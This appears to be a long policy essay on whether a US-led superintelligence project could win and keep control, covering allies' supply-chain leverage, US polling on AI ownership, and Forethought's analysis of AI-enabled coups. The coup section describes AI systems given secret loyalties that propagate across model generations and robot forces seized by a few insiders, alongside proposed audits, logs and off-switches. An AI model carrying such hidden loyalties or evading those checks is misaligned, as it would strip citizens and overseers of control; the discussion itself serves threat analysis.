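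A broad coalition against the United States still seems unlikely while China frightens its neighbours more than the United States does. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply much of what American AI depends on, and all three rely on American protection. In Walt's terms, they side with the United States to balance against China. If American superintelligence made China harmless, they would need that protection less, but the United States would also need them less.

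Many other countries would rather not choose between the United States and China. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) points out that many states have hedged between great powers for decades. Hass's *US-China AI Competition* (2025) recommends that Southeast Asian countries keep hedging, because countries that seem to belong to one side have fewer options and face more danger.

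Countries may soon find it harder to hedge between the United States and China. Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026) reports that a draft American letter warns 35 countries that they can't also join China's AI framework. All 35 signed an American statement on AI in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Drafts Ultimatum for Allies Joining China's AI Bloc* (2026). Some also belong to Pax Silica, a non-binding American framework for securing supplies of minerals, chips and AI models.

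### What other countries could withhold

Other countries' bargaining power depends on how soon the leader would miss what they supply and how long it would take to replace it. The times in this table are rough estimates, and superintelligence might shorten all of them:

| Source of leverage | Main holders | When a cut-off would hurt | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print advanced chips | The Netherlands, with German optics | Gradually, as machines need servicing and new factories can't open | A decade or more |
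| Advanced chips | Taiwan | Within weeks | About five years |
| Memory chips | South Korea | Within weeks | Three to five years |
| Chip chemicals and equipment | Japan | Within months, as stocks run out | Three to ten years |
| Minerals | China, Australia, Chile, Congo and others | Within months | Five to ten years |
| Energy and data-centre sites | Gulf states, Canada and the Nordic countries | When planned sites fail to open | One to four years |
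| Customers | Europe, India, Japan and many others | Within months, as income falls | Until the government pays or the home market grows enough |
| Factories and industrial skill | Germany, Japan and South Korea | Gradually | Until robots and factories at home are as good |

ASML's machines are the hardest of these things to replace, but withholding them would take a long time to do harm because factories could keep making chips with the machines they already have. The United States could also retaliate, because ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego.

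Taiwan could quickly do much more damage. If a leader's computing power normally grew 2.5-fold a year, a year without new chips would leave it with 40% of what it had expected. But Taiwan's leverage is shrinking, because the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has started making advanced chips in Arizona and plans to invest $165 billion there. If an intelligence explosion came mainly from better software, the leader might also complete it with the chips it already had.

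Foreign customers matter because the American data-centre boom is premised on a worldwide market, as Dean Ball says in the passage Willison quotes. A government could do without these customers for a smaller project, but not easily for the whole boom.

Data-centre sites are valuable mainly when a country can open them quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. If that cost grows in proportion to size, a country that could open a gigawatt site a year sooner would save a company about $5 billion. Once the site is open, the host still controls its power and permits, but the company can build the next one elsewhere.

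In Winter-Levy's analysis, how much countries need this leverage depends on how fast AI is improving and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap alternatives. If cheap models are nearly as good, a country that loses access to the best ones can manage without them. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States has the motive and the ability to restrict access. Winter-Levy thinks supply-chain leverage is useful in almost every future, but most useful in this last case.

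### Leicht's advice to middle powers

Leicht thinks most countries are on course to bear the risks of AI but get few of its benefits. He told 80,000 Hours that being a few months behind may not matter much yet, because a new product can take two years to reach customers. In a heavily automated economy, though, a country that always started a few months earlier could test its products, learn from the results and pull further ahead. Other countries might still get richer, but they would have little power to refuse if the leader wanted their land or resources.

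He wants middle powers to make themselves useful enough that the United States keeps sharing its best AI. They could build data centres for American companies and ask in return to get the same models as American customers, at the same time. He thinks offering a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years would probably be enough.

Leicht would rather see countries make these deals with companies than with the US government. He cites as a warning a technology agreement between Britain and the United States that ran into trouble after American negotiators brought food standards into the talks. A company that depended on foreign data centres would have its own reasons to lobby Washington against cutting off their host countries.

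A promise of equal access protects countries against commercial discrimination much better than against a security crisis. When Anthropic switched off Fable, Americans lost it too, so such a promise wouldn't have helped anyone. For the most dangerous models, Leicht expects Washington to demand strict security and limits on ties with China. Countries that want those models would therefore have to give up some of their freedom to hedge between the US and China.

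If this approach fails, he thinks middle powers can only be sure of having frontier AI if they build it together. He estimates that this would cost $500 billion over four years, including $275–300 billion for about three million advanced chips and the data centres to run them. He suggests starting with the EU, Canada and Australia. A private company would do the work, and each government would deal with it through a senior official. Members would commit most of their money and other resources at the start so they couldn't take them back if the United States offered a better deal.

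The project would cost the EU, Canada and Australia around 0.5% of the roughly $25 trillion they together produce each year, slightly more than the Manhattan Project's peak share of American output. They could afford it, but Leicht doubts they will try. The project would need chips from American companies and probably American coding agents, and the United States could withhold both or retaliate over trade and defence. He also expects the price to rise by at least $100 billion for every six months they wait.

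guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, praises Leicht's essay but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing. That seems a fair concern, since a government could read the estimate, decide that it can't compete and ignore the cheaper options. Leicht himself expects some readers to treat the essay as a plan and others to treat it as proof that the plan is hopeless.

His fallback is for countries to own things that stay scarce when intelligence is plentiful. A robot factory, for example, could test an AI's designs, measure the results and send the data back to improve the next version. Countries would need flexible workers, modern equipment and rules that let factories share data. They would also have to stop foreign investors from buying these factories before the owners realised their value. Tourism and handmade goods would help less, since tourism rarely exceeds 10% of GDP even in countries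 known for it.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep a meaningful say over their technology. Good factories would protect a middle power only temporarily against a state that can build better ones. The main weakness of Leicht's fallback, as Reed (2026) summarises it, is that the United States would still have more leverage and a reason to rebuild these industries at home.

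### Off-switches and shared control of computing

Forethought has a more confrontational plan. Middle powers would help the United States compete with China, but would be ready to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead if Washington denied them frontier AI. They might later demand the ability to destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promises.

The threat to supply China would be powerful but dangerous to carry out. Supplying China could give it the computing power it lacks, intensify the race, and leave Taiwan and Japan dependent on the country they fear most. Washington might reasonably doubt that they would do it.

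Forethought's final safeguard is for the United States to build a superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries or interfere with their governments. The United States could still become much richer than everyone else. To make the AI's refusal binding, it would have to give up the ability to retrain or replace the AI, which would mean permanently handing it political and military power. Forethought accepts that this might seem insane to Americans. Other countries would also find it hard to verify this commitment, because checking how the AI was trained wouldn't show whether people could later overpower it.

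Shared control of computing would leave more of the power with governments. An international organisation would keep most advanced chips in a few secure facilities and coordinate development there. Both the organisation and individual member states could stop dangerous work, by means ranging from shared off-switches to military force. Britain, France or the EU could start a coalition, leave it open to others, and announce in advance which projects its members would treat as a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage rivals, but shared control would give states an agreed way to stop a project before anyone resorted to sabotage.

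Requiring several states to agree before stopping a project greatly reduces the risk of a mistaken halt. Suppose 20 states each have a 2% chance of wrongly ordering a halt in a given year, and their mistakes are independent. If any one of them can stop the work, the chance of at least one mistaken halt that year is 33%. If three must agree, it falls below 1%. But requiring three also makes it easier for a powerful member to block a justified halt by bribing or threatening the others.

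Middle powers could also help the great powers check on each other. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that they can gain influence through audits and certification when the United States and China can't verify each other's claims about AI. They would need to stay on reasonably good terms with both sides to do this, which is another reason to hedge.

Shared control is almost the opposite of a single-state plan, because it gives many governments the power to stop the leading country. The United States would be most likely to agree to it if it feared losing control of its own AI or expected other countries to sabotage that AI. It would have much less reason to agree if it were confident of winning safely.

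### What governments are doing

European governments are spending heavily on their own AI, but far less than they would need to reach the frontier. In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, which aims to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Five gigafactories would together have about half a million chips, a sixth of what Leicht thinks a frontier project needs. Chatham House describes smaller steps, such as a Dutch plan for a government-controlled military cloud and ASML's €1.3 billion investment in the French developer Mistral. Europe could need more than a decade to end some of its military dependence on American technology.

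Defence needs make it harder for Europe to break with Washington. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how Washington decides which allies can use the models with the strongest hacking abilities. A country that needs those models to defend its power grid has a reason to stay close to the United States even if it resents the arrangement.

Asian allies are also trying to depend less on others. According to Chatham House, Japan subsidises domestic cloud services and AI companies, and uses its strength in chip-making to build more of the technology at home. China might benefit from these efforts. Wang's *In the age of AI sovereignty anxiety* cites a Chinese academic who argues that Europe can't really be independent in AI and that China should make its products indispensable to middle powers.

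Gulf states have mostly sided with the United States. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that is eventually meant to use five gigawatts of power. In November the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Leicht thinks the Emirates couldn't ask for much in return because it was hard enough to persuade Washington to export the chips at all.

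India is hedging more actively. In 2024 its government approved a national AI programme of about $1.2 billion, which gives researchers and companies cheap access to tens of thousands of chips. In February 2026 it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which promoted wider access to AI for developing countries, and it joined Pax Silica during the summit. India wants American chips and investment, but it also wants models and public services it controls. It has enough potential customers to be worth courting.

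### Poorer countries

Most poorer countries have much less to bargain with and could gain or lose more. Medical advice, tutoring and farming help from AI would be most valuable where doctors, teachers and agricultural experts are scarce. Cheap imports could also help, but countries whose workers lost export jobs to AI would have less money to buy them.

A growth model from 2026 shows how expensive late adoption could be. It treats the economy as a set of tasks, each of which people or machines can do:

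Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1 − f))^(1 − f)

As AI improves, the share of tasks that machines do rises along an S-shaped curve, and total output grows faster. A poor country follows the same curve several years later, because its workers are cheaper to employ and its machines cost more to finance and run.

The delay equals the time machine costs take to halve, multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the country's cost disadvantage. If costs halve every three years and machines cost ten times as much relative to workers as they do in the leading economies, the delay is about ten years (3 × log₂10). Restrictions that doubled this disadvantage would add another three years.

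In the central scenario, the leading economies take 15 years to automate fully, poorer countries do so ten years later, and full automation brings growth of 18% a year. After 25 years, average incomes in the developing world are about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay, mostly because ten years of growth at 18% would have multiplied them about fivefold. Shortening the delay by one year is worth about $42.6 trillion in today's money, or almost $8,000 for each of the 5.4 billion people in the model.

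These figures depend heavily on robots being able to do most physical work. If they can't, growth would slow sooner and poorer countries could specialise in the work that still needed people. The IMF's high-adoption scenario for sub-Saharan Africa has AI adding only about 4% to output over ten years. But the model may also be too optimistic, since it assumes poor countries will eventually automate as fully as rich ones. Many still lack earlier technologies such as reliable electricity.

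Poor countries that adopt AI quickly could still be vulnerable if they depend on other countries for it. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that access to models, chips and data centres is becoming a tool of diplomatic pressure.

Open-weight models protect countries from being cut off, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. ORF Middle East (2026) contrasts Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos with DeepSeek's release of two open-weight models in April. Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment writes that African developers' choice of model depends on affordability, access and agency. Chinese models often suit them well. But open models still need chips and electricity, and China could stop releasing new versions.

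An American nonproliferation plan would probably have to ban the most capable open models. Poor countries would then lose the cheapest AI that nobody can take away from them. Access to American models over the internet wouldn't make up for that loss unless it came with strong guarantees of continued service, and perhaps permission to keep less dangerous models on their own machines.

In official statements, poorer countries have asked for resources as well as a say over the rules. In April 2025 African governments meeting in Kigali called for a $60 billion fund to pay for computing, training and local companies. That July the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, said the United Nations should be at the centre of AI governance and called for fairer access to the technology. In Latin America, Chile's national AI centre has led development of Latam-GPT, an open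 regional model based on Meta's Llama.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on governance. It appointed the panel's members the following February by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The panel can publish evidence, but neither it nor the dialogue can order a country to share chips or stop a project. Other countries can therefore outvote the United States at the UN by a wide margin and still be unable to restrain it.

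### Could they block, delay or charge for an American exit?

A single essential supplier could seriously disrupt an American AI project, since most advanced chips need Taiwanese factories and all of them need Dutch machines. Suppliers need a coalition mainly to withstand American retaliation. Taiwan would risk losing American military protection, and the Netherlands could face tariffs and lose access to American software. A coalition could share these losses, but the United States could tempt any member to leave by offering it better access to AI. A permanent blockade therefore seems unlikely unless American conduct makes allies fear the United States more than China or Russia.

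A delay is more plausible. Suppliers could hold up equipment or chips for several months and demand inspections, a pause or guaranteed access. They would have to do this before the United States had stockpiled enough chips or built replacement factories. They would also have to limit China's supplies, or a delay meant to make AI development safer might instead help China catch up.

The most realistic option for middle powers is to ask for equal access, secure data centres on their own territory and a share in decisions in exchange for helping the United States win. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that American leadership gives Washington a narrow and probably shrinking window to shape how AI spreads. Allies therefore have bargaining power now, but once superintelligence made their factories and markets unnecessary, they would have little leverage left to enforce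 the deal.

Poorer countries can demand much less at first, but their bargaining power might last longer. They have little that the United States needs to build superintelligence, yet a worldwide ban would depend on what happened inside their borders. As training becomes cheaper, more places can host a forbidden project. In the earlier example where costs fell fourfold a year, a company with $10 million could afford to train the banned model after five years. By then, the winner would have to either get permission to inspect server rooms in countries it had previously ignored or search them by force.

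## Would citizens accept the project and keep control of it?

Other countries could bargain with an American project from outside, but Americans would pay for it and live under whoever ended up controlling it. They could approve of the project without any control over it. In an August 1945 Gallup poll, 85% of Americans approved of using the atomic bomb on Japan, but almost none of them had known the bomb existed until that month.

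### What Americans say about superintelligence and China

Pollsters have asked Americans about parts of the plan, but they seem not to have asked directly whether the government should build superintelligence before China does. Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gave 2,000 adults a definition of superhuman AI and surveyed them between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute campaigns against building such AI, but the survey mentioned benefits as well as risks. Of those surveyed, 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Only 16% wanted companies to go ahead as usual or as fast as possible. While 59% considered competition with other countries a good reason to build it, 65% considered the concentration of power in whoever created it a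 good reason not to.

A national project would therefore need to win over people who want proof of safety first. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* describes a 2025 statement in which many prominent people called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in".

In AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. People tend to agree with statements pollsters offer, so the poll's forced choices are more informative. Voters preferred safety rules to a temporary ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%, but they preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

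Poll answers about China depend heavily on the alternative offered. AIPI found that 71% prioritized keeping AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% prioritized developers' freedom to innovate. A December 2025 Fox News poll asked voters to choose between staying ahead of countries like China and managing the risks. Eight in ten chose a careful approach and two in ten chose speed. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll from September in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether to accept falling behind to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

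Voters seem comfortable with denying AI to rivals, since 64% in AIPI's poll supported export restrictions and 16% opposed them. They are much less comfortable with rapid development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) puts the share who hold that view at 64%. A project that used its lead to work on safety might be popular, but one that cut corners to finish first probably wouldn't be.

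### The ownership debate of 2026

On 1 June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, released a video promoting his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. Fortune (2026) reported that the act would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares to a public fund. The government would also get seats on the companies' boards and could block decisions that hurt citizens, according to Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan*.

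Four days later, Trump said the government might take stakes in the same companies. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) links the remark to pressure from Trump's supporters, who were worried about lost jobs and the power of a few technologists.

Both ideas are mostly about who benefits from AI at home. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* links their popularity to layoffs at companies that were spending more on AI, and to the argument that the public paid for much of the underlying research. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) offered 1,000 adults seven policies in July, and the most common choice, at 39.9%, was taxing AI companies to pay every American a dividend. People can want that dividend without being willing to fund a secret project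 to dominate China.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for full nationalisation of the AI companies. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs and treats taking it from them as a question of sovereignty. He argues that the public can't see inside the labs, so it can't tell whether they are building something that could cause extinction or exaggerating to attract investors. He would pay the owners nothing and use the Defense Production Act, though current law probably allows neither. He also objects to AI companies embedding themselves in the security state, so a secret military project would probably not satisfy him.

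Adam Thierer makes the opposite case in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation, and he rejects both. Either way, officials would decide which companies and technical approaches to support, and he thinks competition does this better. He also fears that nationalisation would threaten free speech, and he prefers broad taxes and general regulations. Supporters of a national project could accept that competition is better for innovation, since they want fewer competing developers, but they would still have to answer his worry about political control.

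Part-ownership could work against a single-state plan. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that a government with shares in Nvidia would want it to sell more chips, at home and abroad. That government would lose money by enforcing its own export controls.

Polls on government ownership give very different results. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) found strong support for the Sanders plan, while Opinion Today (2026) carried a CNBC poll that found little support for federal ownership. Two polls from August 2025, when the government was taking its stake in Intel, also conflict. Napolitan News Service (2025) found most voters opposed to government stakes, while The Washington Times (2025) reported a majority in favour.

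| What the poll asked about | Date and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI companies transfer half their stock to a fund the public owns | 18–29 June 2026, part of a sample of 1,690 adults | 69% support |
| The same, naming Sanders | Same poll, the other respondents | 64% support |
| Federal ownership of part of American companies | July 2026, CNBC poll | 19% call it appropriate, 49% don't |
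| A significant federal stake in a private company | August 2025, 1,000 registered voters | 23% call it appropriate, 56% disapprove |
| A stake in national-security companies that receive taxpayers' money | 22 August 2025, 600 respondents | 62% support |

People seem to like the idea of owning something themselves, or of getting a return on their taxes, much more than the idea of federal ownership. A national project would look more like federal ownership. Napolitan's respondents favoured the government's Intel stake by 43% to 38%, but they also wanted the government to sell it as soon as possible, by 43% to 32%.

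### Whom people trust to decide

Americans would rather have the government judge safety than the companies. In Verasight's June poll, 49% wanted the government to have the final say in a dispute over safety, and 15% wanted the companies to. But they don't trust the government much either. Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026) surveyed 1,800 registered voters in December 2025. It found that 39% didn't trust the Trump administration at all to regulate AI in a way that protected the public, and 15% trusted it a great deal. A national project would probably answer to the president, but only 11% in the Fox News poll wanted him to oversee AI.

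Trust also seems to depend on party. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, based on a February 2026 survey, found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. A project that lasted through a change of president might keep about the same level of support while its supporters and opponents switched sides.

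Many people also want limits on what the government can do with AI. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a survey of 1,976 adults on 25 February, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Of those surveyed, 53% would let AI companies forbid uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while 29% thought the companies must give the military full access. Respondents also opposed using emergency laws to force companies to comply, by 45% to 35%.

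### How AI could make cooperation unnecessary

On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out and that he did not carry out the order. The lawmakers voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, which lasted about six hours.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues, as Katzke and Futerman do, that advanced AI could remove this protection. Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers. If AI can do all of these jobs, strikes or mass resignations become much less effective.

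A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. Suppose each person involved has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plot with 1,000 people then has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of staying secret (0.99^1000), while one with 20 people has an 82% chance.

Forethought describes three ways AI could make a coup easier. First, AI systems could openly obey one leader. A president could insist that military robots follow the commander-in-chief, and in a crisis the army might deploy them before anyone had decided what they should do if the president's orders were illegal.

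Second, AI systems could have secret loyalties. The head of a project could tell the AI systems doing its research to train the next generation to serve him while appearing to serve the public. Each generation would pass this loyalty to the next, until one of them controlled the army's weapons. Inserting such a loyalty today would take a lot of skilled work, and colleagues would probably notice, but the danger grows as AI takes over the research.

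Third, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. They might use it to hack the army's robots, design weapons in secret or plan a political takeover that stayed just inside the law. This route doesn't require the army to have replaced its soldiers with robots.

These dangers reinforce each other. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the director of an American superintelligence project replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He has it build a hidden loyalty into every later system and eventually uses the army's robots to surround the White House.

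The coup scenario requires AI far beyond today's, and some routes also require robots that can replace soldiers. That is a reason to doubt that such a coup is close, but it is a poor defence of a single-state plan, which aims to build AI at least that powerful.

### Secrecy, emergencies and instructions

The courts, Congress and chain of command that Aschenbrenner relies on can only restrain what they know about. Harry Truman was vice-president for almost three months but learned the details of the Manhattan Project only after he became president. After 2001, the National Security Agency secretly collected the phone records of millions of Americans. Some members of Congress knew about the programme and objected to it, but couldn't tell the public why. In early 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a related surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government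 had spied on them. Edward Snowden leaked details of the phone programme a few months later. In 2015 an appeals court found it illegal and Congress ended it.

American institutions corrected the abuse only after a human employee, Snowden, broke the rules to reveal it. An AI workforce might have no one who would do the same unless its designers had trained it to report wrongdoing.

Emergency powers would weaken the checks further. An American president can declare a national emergency alone, and Congress generally needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to end it over his veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency stayed in force. A race to superintelligence would give a president a plausible reason to declare an emergency and keep it going.

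Elections might also come too late. Americans elect Congress every two years, so a six-month intelligence explosion would have about a one in four chance of including a national election.

The instructions the AI follows could matter as much as any law about the project. Forethought wants AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, but someone has to tell the AI what the law means. In 2002, US Justice Department lawyers advised that harsh interrogation methods were legal, advice the department later withdrew. If the president's lawyers settled every dispute about the law, the project's AI would follow the law as the president understood it.

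An AI that judged for itself when to disobey could also be dangerous, because it might disobey for bad reasons. Designers could reduce this danger by letting it refuse orders but never resist being shut down or retrained. Whoever could order the retraining would then have a lot of power, so the project would need to have several people from different institutions approve any retraining.

### Private labs and built-in checks

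Leaving AI to private companies wouldn't remove the risk. Citizens can't vote out a chief executive, and Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to create secret loyalties. Voters share some of this distrust. In a June 2026 Fox News poll (*Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*), 52% saw Big Tech as the greater threat to the country's future, and 47% saw big government. In 2019, 35% had chosen Big Tech and 58% big government.

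But a chief executive who wanted to seize power would first have to defeat the state, while a president already commands it. Competing companies can also expose each other. A government project run by a contractor could create both dangers, since an executive could tamper with the AI and a president could misuse it.

Forethought recommends avoiding a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If the government builds one anyway, Forethought wants legislative committees, courts and ideally allied nations to oversee it. Further safeguards include:

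- Auditors who can examine the models, training data and code for hidden loyalties.
- Security that stops even the most senior executives from secretly altering a model.
- Logs of who uses the AI and for what, which several independent people review.
- Military command divided so that nobody controls enough robots for a coup, and off-switches that don't rely on the AI's judgement.
- Military AI from several independent suppliers.

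The last safeguard, dividing the robot force among several suppliers, makes a disloyal majority less likely but a disloyal minority more likely. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of building a hidden loyalty into its robots, independently of the others. With one supplier, there is a 10% chance that the whole force is disloyal. With three equal suppliers, the chance that most of the force is disloyal falls to about 3%, but the chance that at least a third of it is disloyal rises to 27%. As Forethought notes, coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces stayed out. Dividing supply therefore helps only if the loyal robots would fight the disloyal ones.

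A single-state plan also conflicts with some of these safeguards. Auditors from outside the project would have much weaker AI than the people they were auditing, and the project's own AI auditors might share the hidden loyalty. Giving more people access to the AI makes a coup harder, but it also makes the AI easier to steal. As a compromise, Forethought proposes giving several trusted bodies access to the AI's dangerous abilities and monitoring how they use them. This seems right, though each additional body gives spies another target.

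A leader could also remove the safeguards. Forethought replies that many potential usurpers would act only if an easy chance came up, and that even powerful people should want protection against coups before they know who will be able to attempt one. The second point is persuasive now but would be much less so to a president who already controlled the project, so Congress would have to write the safeguards into the law that created it.

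### People without a vote

Forethought argues that if the United States had an overwhelming lead in AI, whoever seized power there in a coup could effectively control the rest of the world. Foreigners would share Americans' interest in preventing a coup but would have no vote in US elections, and the US Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution.

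Even good safeguards for Americans could leave foreigners exposed. One of Forethought's more speculative rules would stop autonomous weapons from firing on their own country's citizens but still allow their use abroad. That would make a domestic coup harder but would not protect a Brazilian or an Indian whose government had refused an inspection.

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people with a kind master are still unfree, because they depend on the master staying kind. By that standard, no American promise to share benefits would make the project legitimate abroad unless other countries could enforce it. But a dissident in a dictatorship is already at the mercy of her own rulers, and she might reasonably prefer to depend on an American government that answers to voters, even though she isn't one of them.

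In 2006, Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a less demanding standard for international institutions. They argued that an institution can be legitimate without a world electorate if democratic states continue to consent to it, it respects basic human rights, it follows its own rules, and no feasible alternative would do clearly better. An American project might pass the last test if the alternative were catastrophe, but probably not if a workable treaty were available. Consent would be the harder test after a victory, because a democracy that withdrew its consent might have no way to escape the project's power.

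Americans seem fairly willing to give other countries some say. The Future of Life Institute found that international scientific organisations were among the bodies adults most wanted to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. AIPI's respondents supported shared international safety standards by 55% to 26%, even after reading that such agreements might slow America while China kept going. Republicans supported them by 49% to 33%.

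Allied oversight of the project would give some foreigners a voice, but mostly citizens of rich democracies. People whose governments had refused to join would be among the most likely to face American inspections, and they would have no representative on any oversight body. The project could give them a right to challenge an inspection before an international court, but only the United States could make its own forces obey the ruling.

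## Would one state's dominance last or lead to another arrangement?

If the winner's forces answered only to its own government, everyone else would have to live with its dominance for as long as it lasted. Its end could also be dangerous, because the ban on rival AI projects would probably collapse with it. The best evidence about how long such power lasts comes from the years since 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up and left the United States as the only superpower. Political scientists call a world with a single great power "unipolar".

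### Three forecasts of American dominance

The columnist Charles Krauthammer called the period the "unipolar moment" in 1990. The political scientist Christopher Layne predicted in 1993 that it would give way to a world of several great powers between 2000 and 2010. He reasoned that every state that had tried to dominate the others since about 1500 had provoked them into resisting and had lost. Brooks and Wohlforth recall that by 1999 Samuel Huntington thought the change had already begun.

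In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) argued that American dominance would be durable and peaceful. He reasoned that the United States was so far ahead that balancing against it would be too great a burden for other states, and that the great powers would have less to fight about without a contest for leadership. He thought the main danger was that the United States would withdraw from world affairs.

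In *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro (2013) argued that dominance could last but would not be peaceful. A rising power with a secure nuclear deterrent can survive without matching the leader's army. It may therefore accept second place, provided the leader lets its economy grow and respects its security in its own region. Weak states that oppose the leader have neither a deterrent nor a strong ally, so the leader fights them often. According to Monteiro's *Unrest Assured*, the United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War. Those 22 years were less than a tenth of US history but included more than a quarter of the country's years at war.

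No rival had matched the United States by 2010. Layne had already admitted in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006) that his forecast was wrong. He gave three reasons: other powers had wanted American support as well as protection from American power, the likely challengers had serious problems at home, and opposing an established leader is harder than stopping a rising one. But he still expected balancing eventually, probably by China.

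China's economy grew from about 6% of the size of America's in 1991 to about 64% in 2024, at market exchange rates, but its military spending is still only about a third of America's. In 2013 Monteiro attributed China's decision not to compete globally in conventional weapons to American accommodation. The United States later imposed tariffs and chip controls, and China's nuclear arsenal grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600. That fits Monteiro's theory, but China was already expanding its navy and building artificial islands in the South China Sea by 2014, when American policy was still fairly accommodating. Economic growth alone may have been enough to start the challenge, as Layne would expect.

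Wohlforth was right that American dominance would outlast the 1990s and that the great powers would not fight each other directly. He also thought no major power was likely to make itself the main target of American hostility, but Russia did so when it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Monteiro's theory counts against a single-state AI plan. He thinks China tolerated American dominance because it had a nuclear deterrent and room to grow. A winner that banned advanced AI abroad would restrict other countries' growth, and one that could disarm them would take away their deterrents as well. Supporters can answer that such a winner would no longer need anyone's tolerance. Monteiro accepts this limit to his theory. He calls a state that can control how all the others behave abroad a hegemon instead of a unipolar power, and he doesn't claim to explain what happens next. The record since 1991 is therefore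 most useful for judging a partial victory, in which China and Russia keep their nuclear weapons.

### Which causes of decline would AI remove?

Of the ways a state can lose its dominance, superintelligence could most plausibly stop diffusion, in which rivals imitate the leading state, and balancing, in which they form a coalition against it. A compounding economic lead would make imitation less useful, and a state able to disable rival forces would have little to fear from a coalition. But it would then have to keep every rival from building a comparable AI.

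Overreach is harder to remove. When Alcibiades urged the Athenians to invade Sicily in 415 BC, he told them they had to keep extending their empire or risk falling under someone else's rule. The expedition was a disaster. Layne quotes him to show that dominant states keep expanding because they have to defeat one possible rival after another to preserve their position. A state that had to stop every forbidden AI project would have a similar problem, because any country with enough chips could become a threat.

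Monteiro describes a path to war in which a weak state that fears the leader tries to build nuclear weapons in secret, and the leader attacks because it suspects this. The same thing could happen with AI, in many more countries. Robot soldiers would reduce the winner's costs and casualties. Researchers at Brown University estimate that America's wars after the attacks of September 2001 cost about $8 trillion, including future care for veterans. But if intervention became cheap and killed no Americans, the United States might intervene much more often.

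AI alone would not stop voters from tiring of maintaining their state's dominance, which is close to the danger Wohlforth feared most. A government could remove that danger only by making its foreign commitments independent of elections or by making elections meaningless.

### From dominance to permanence

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and it effectively controls major matters such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, and could allow much variety beneath it. Bostrom thinks one will probably form eventually.

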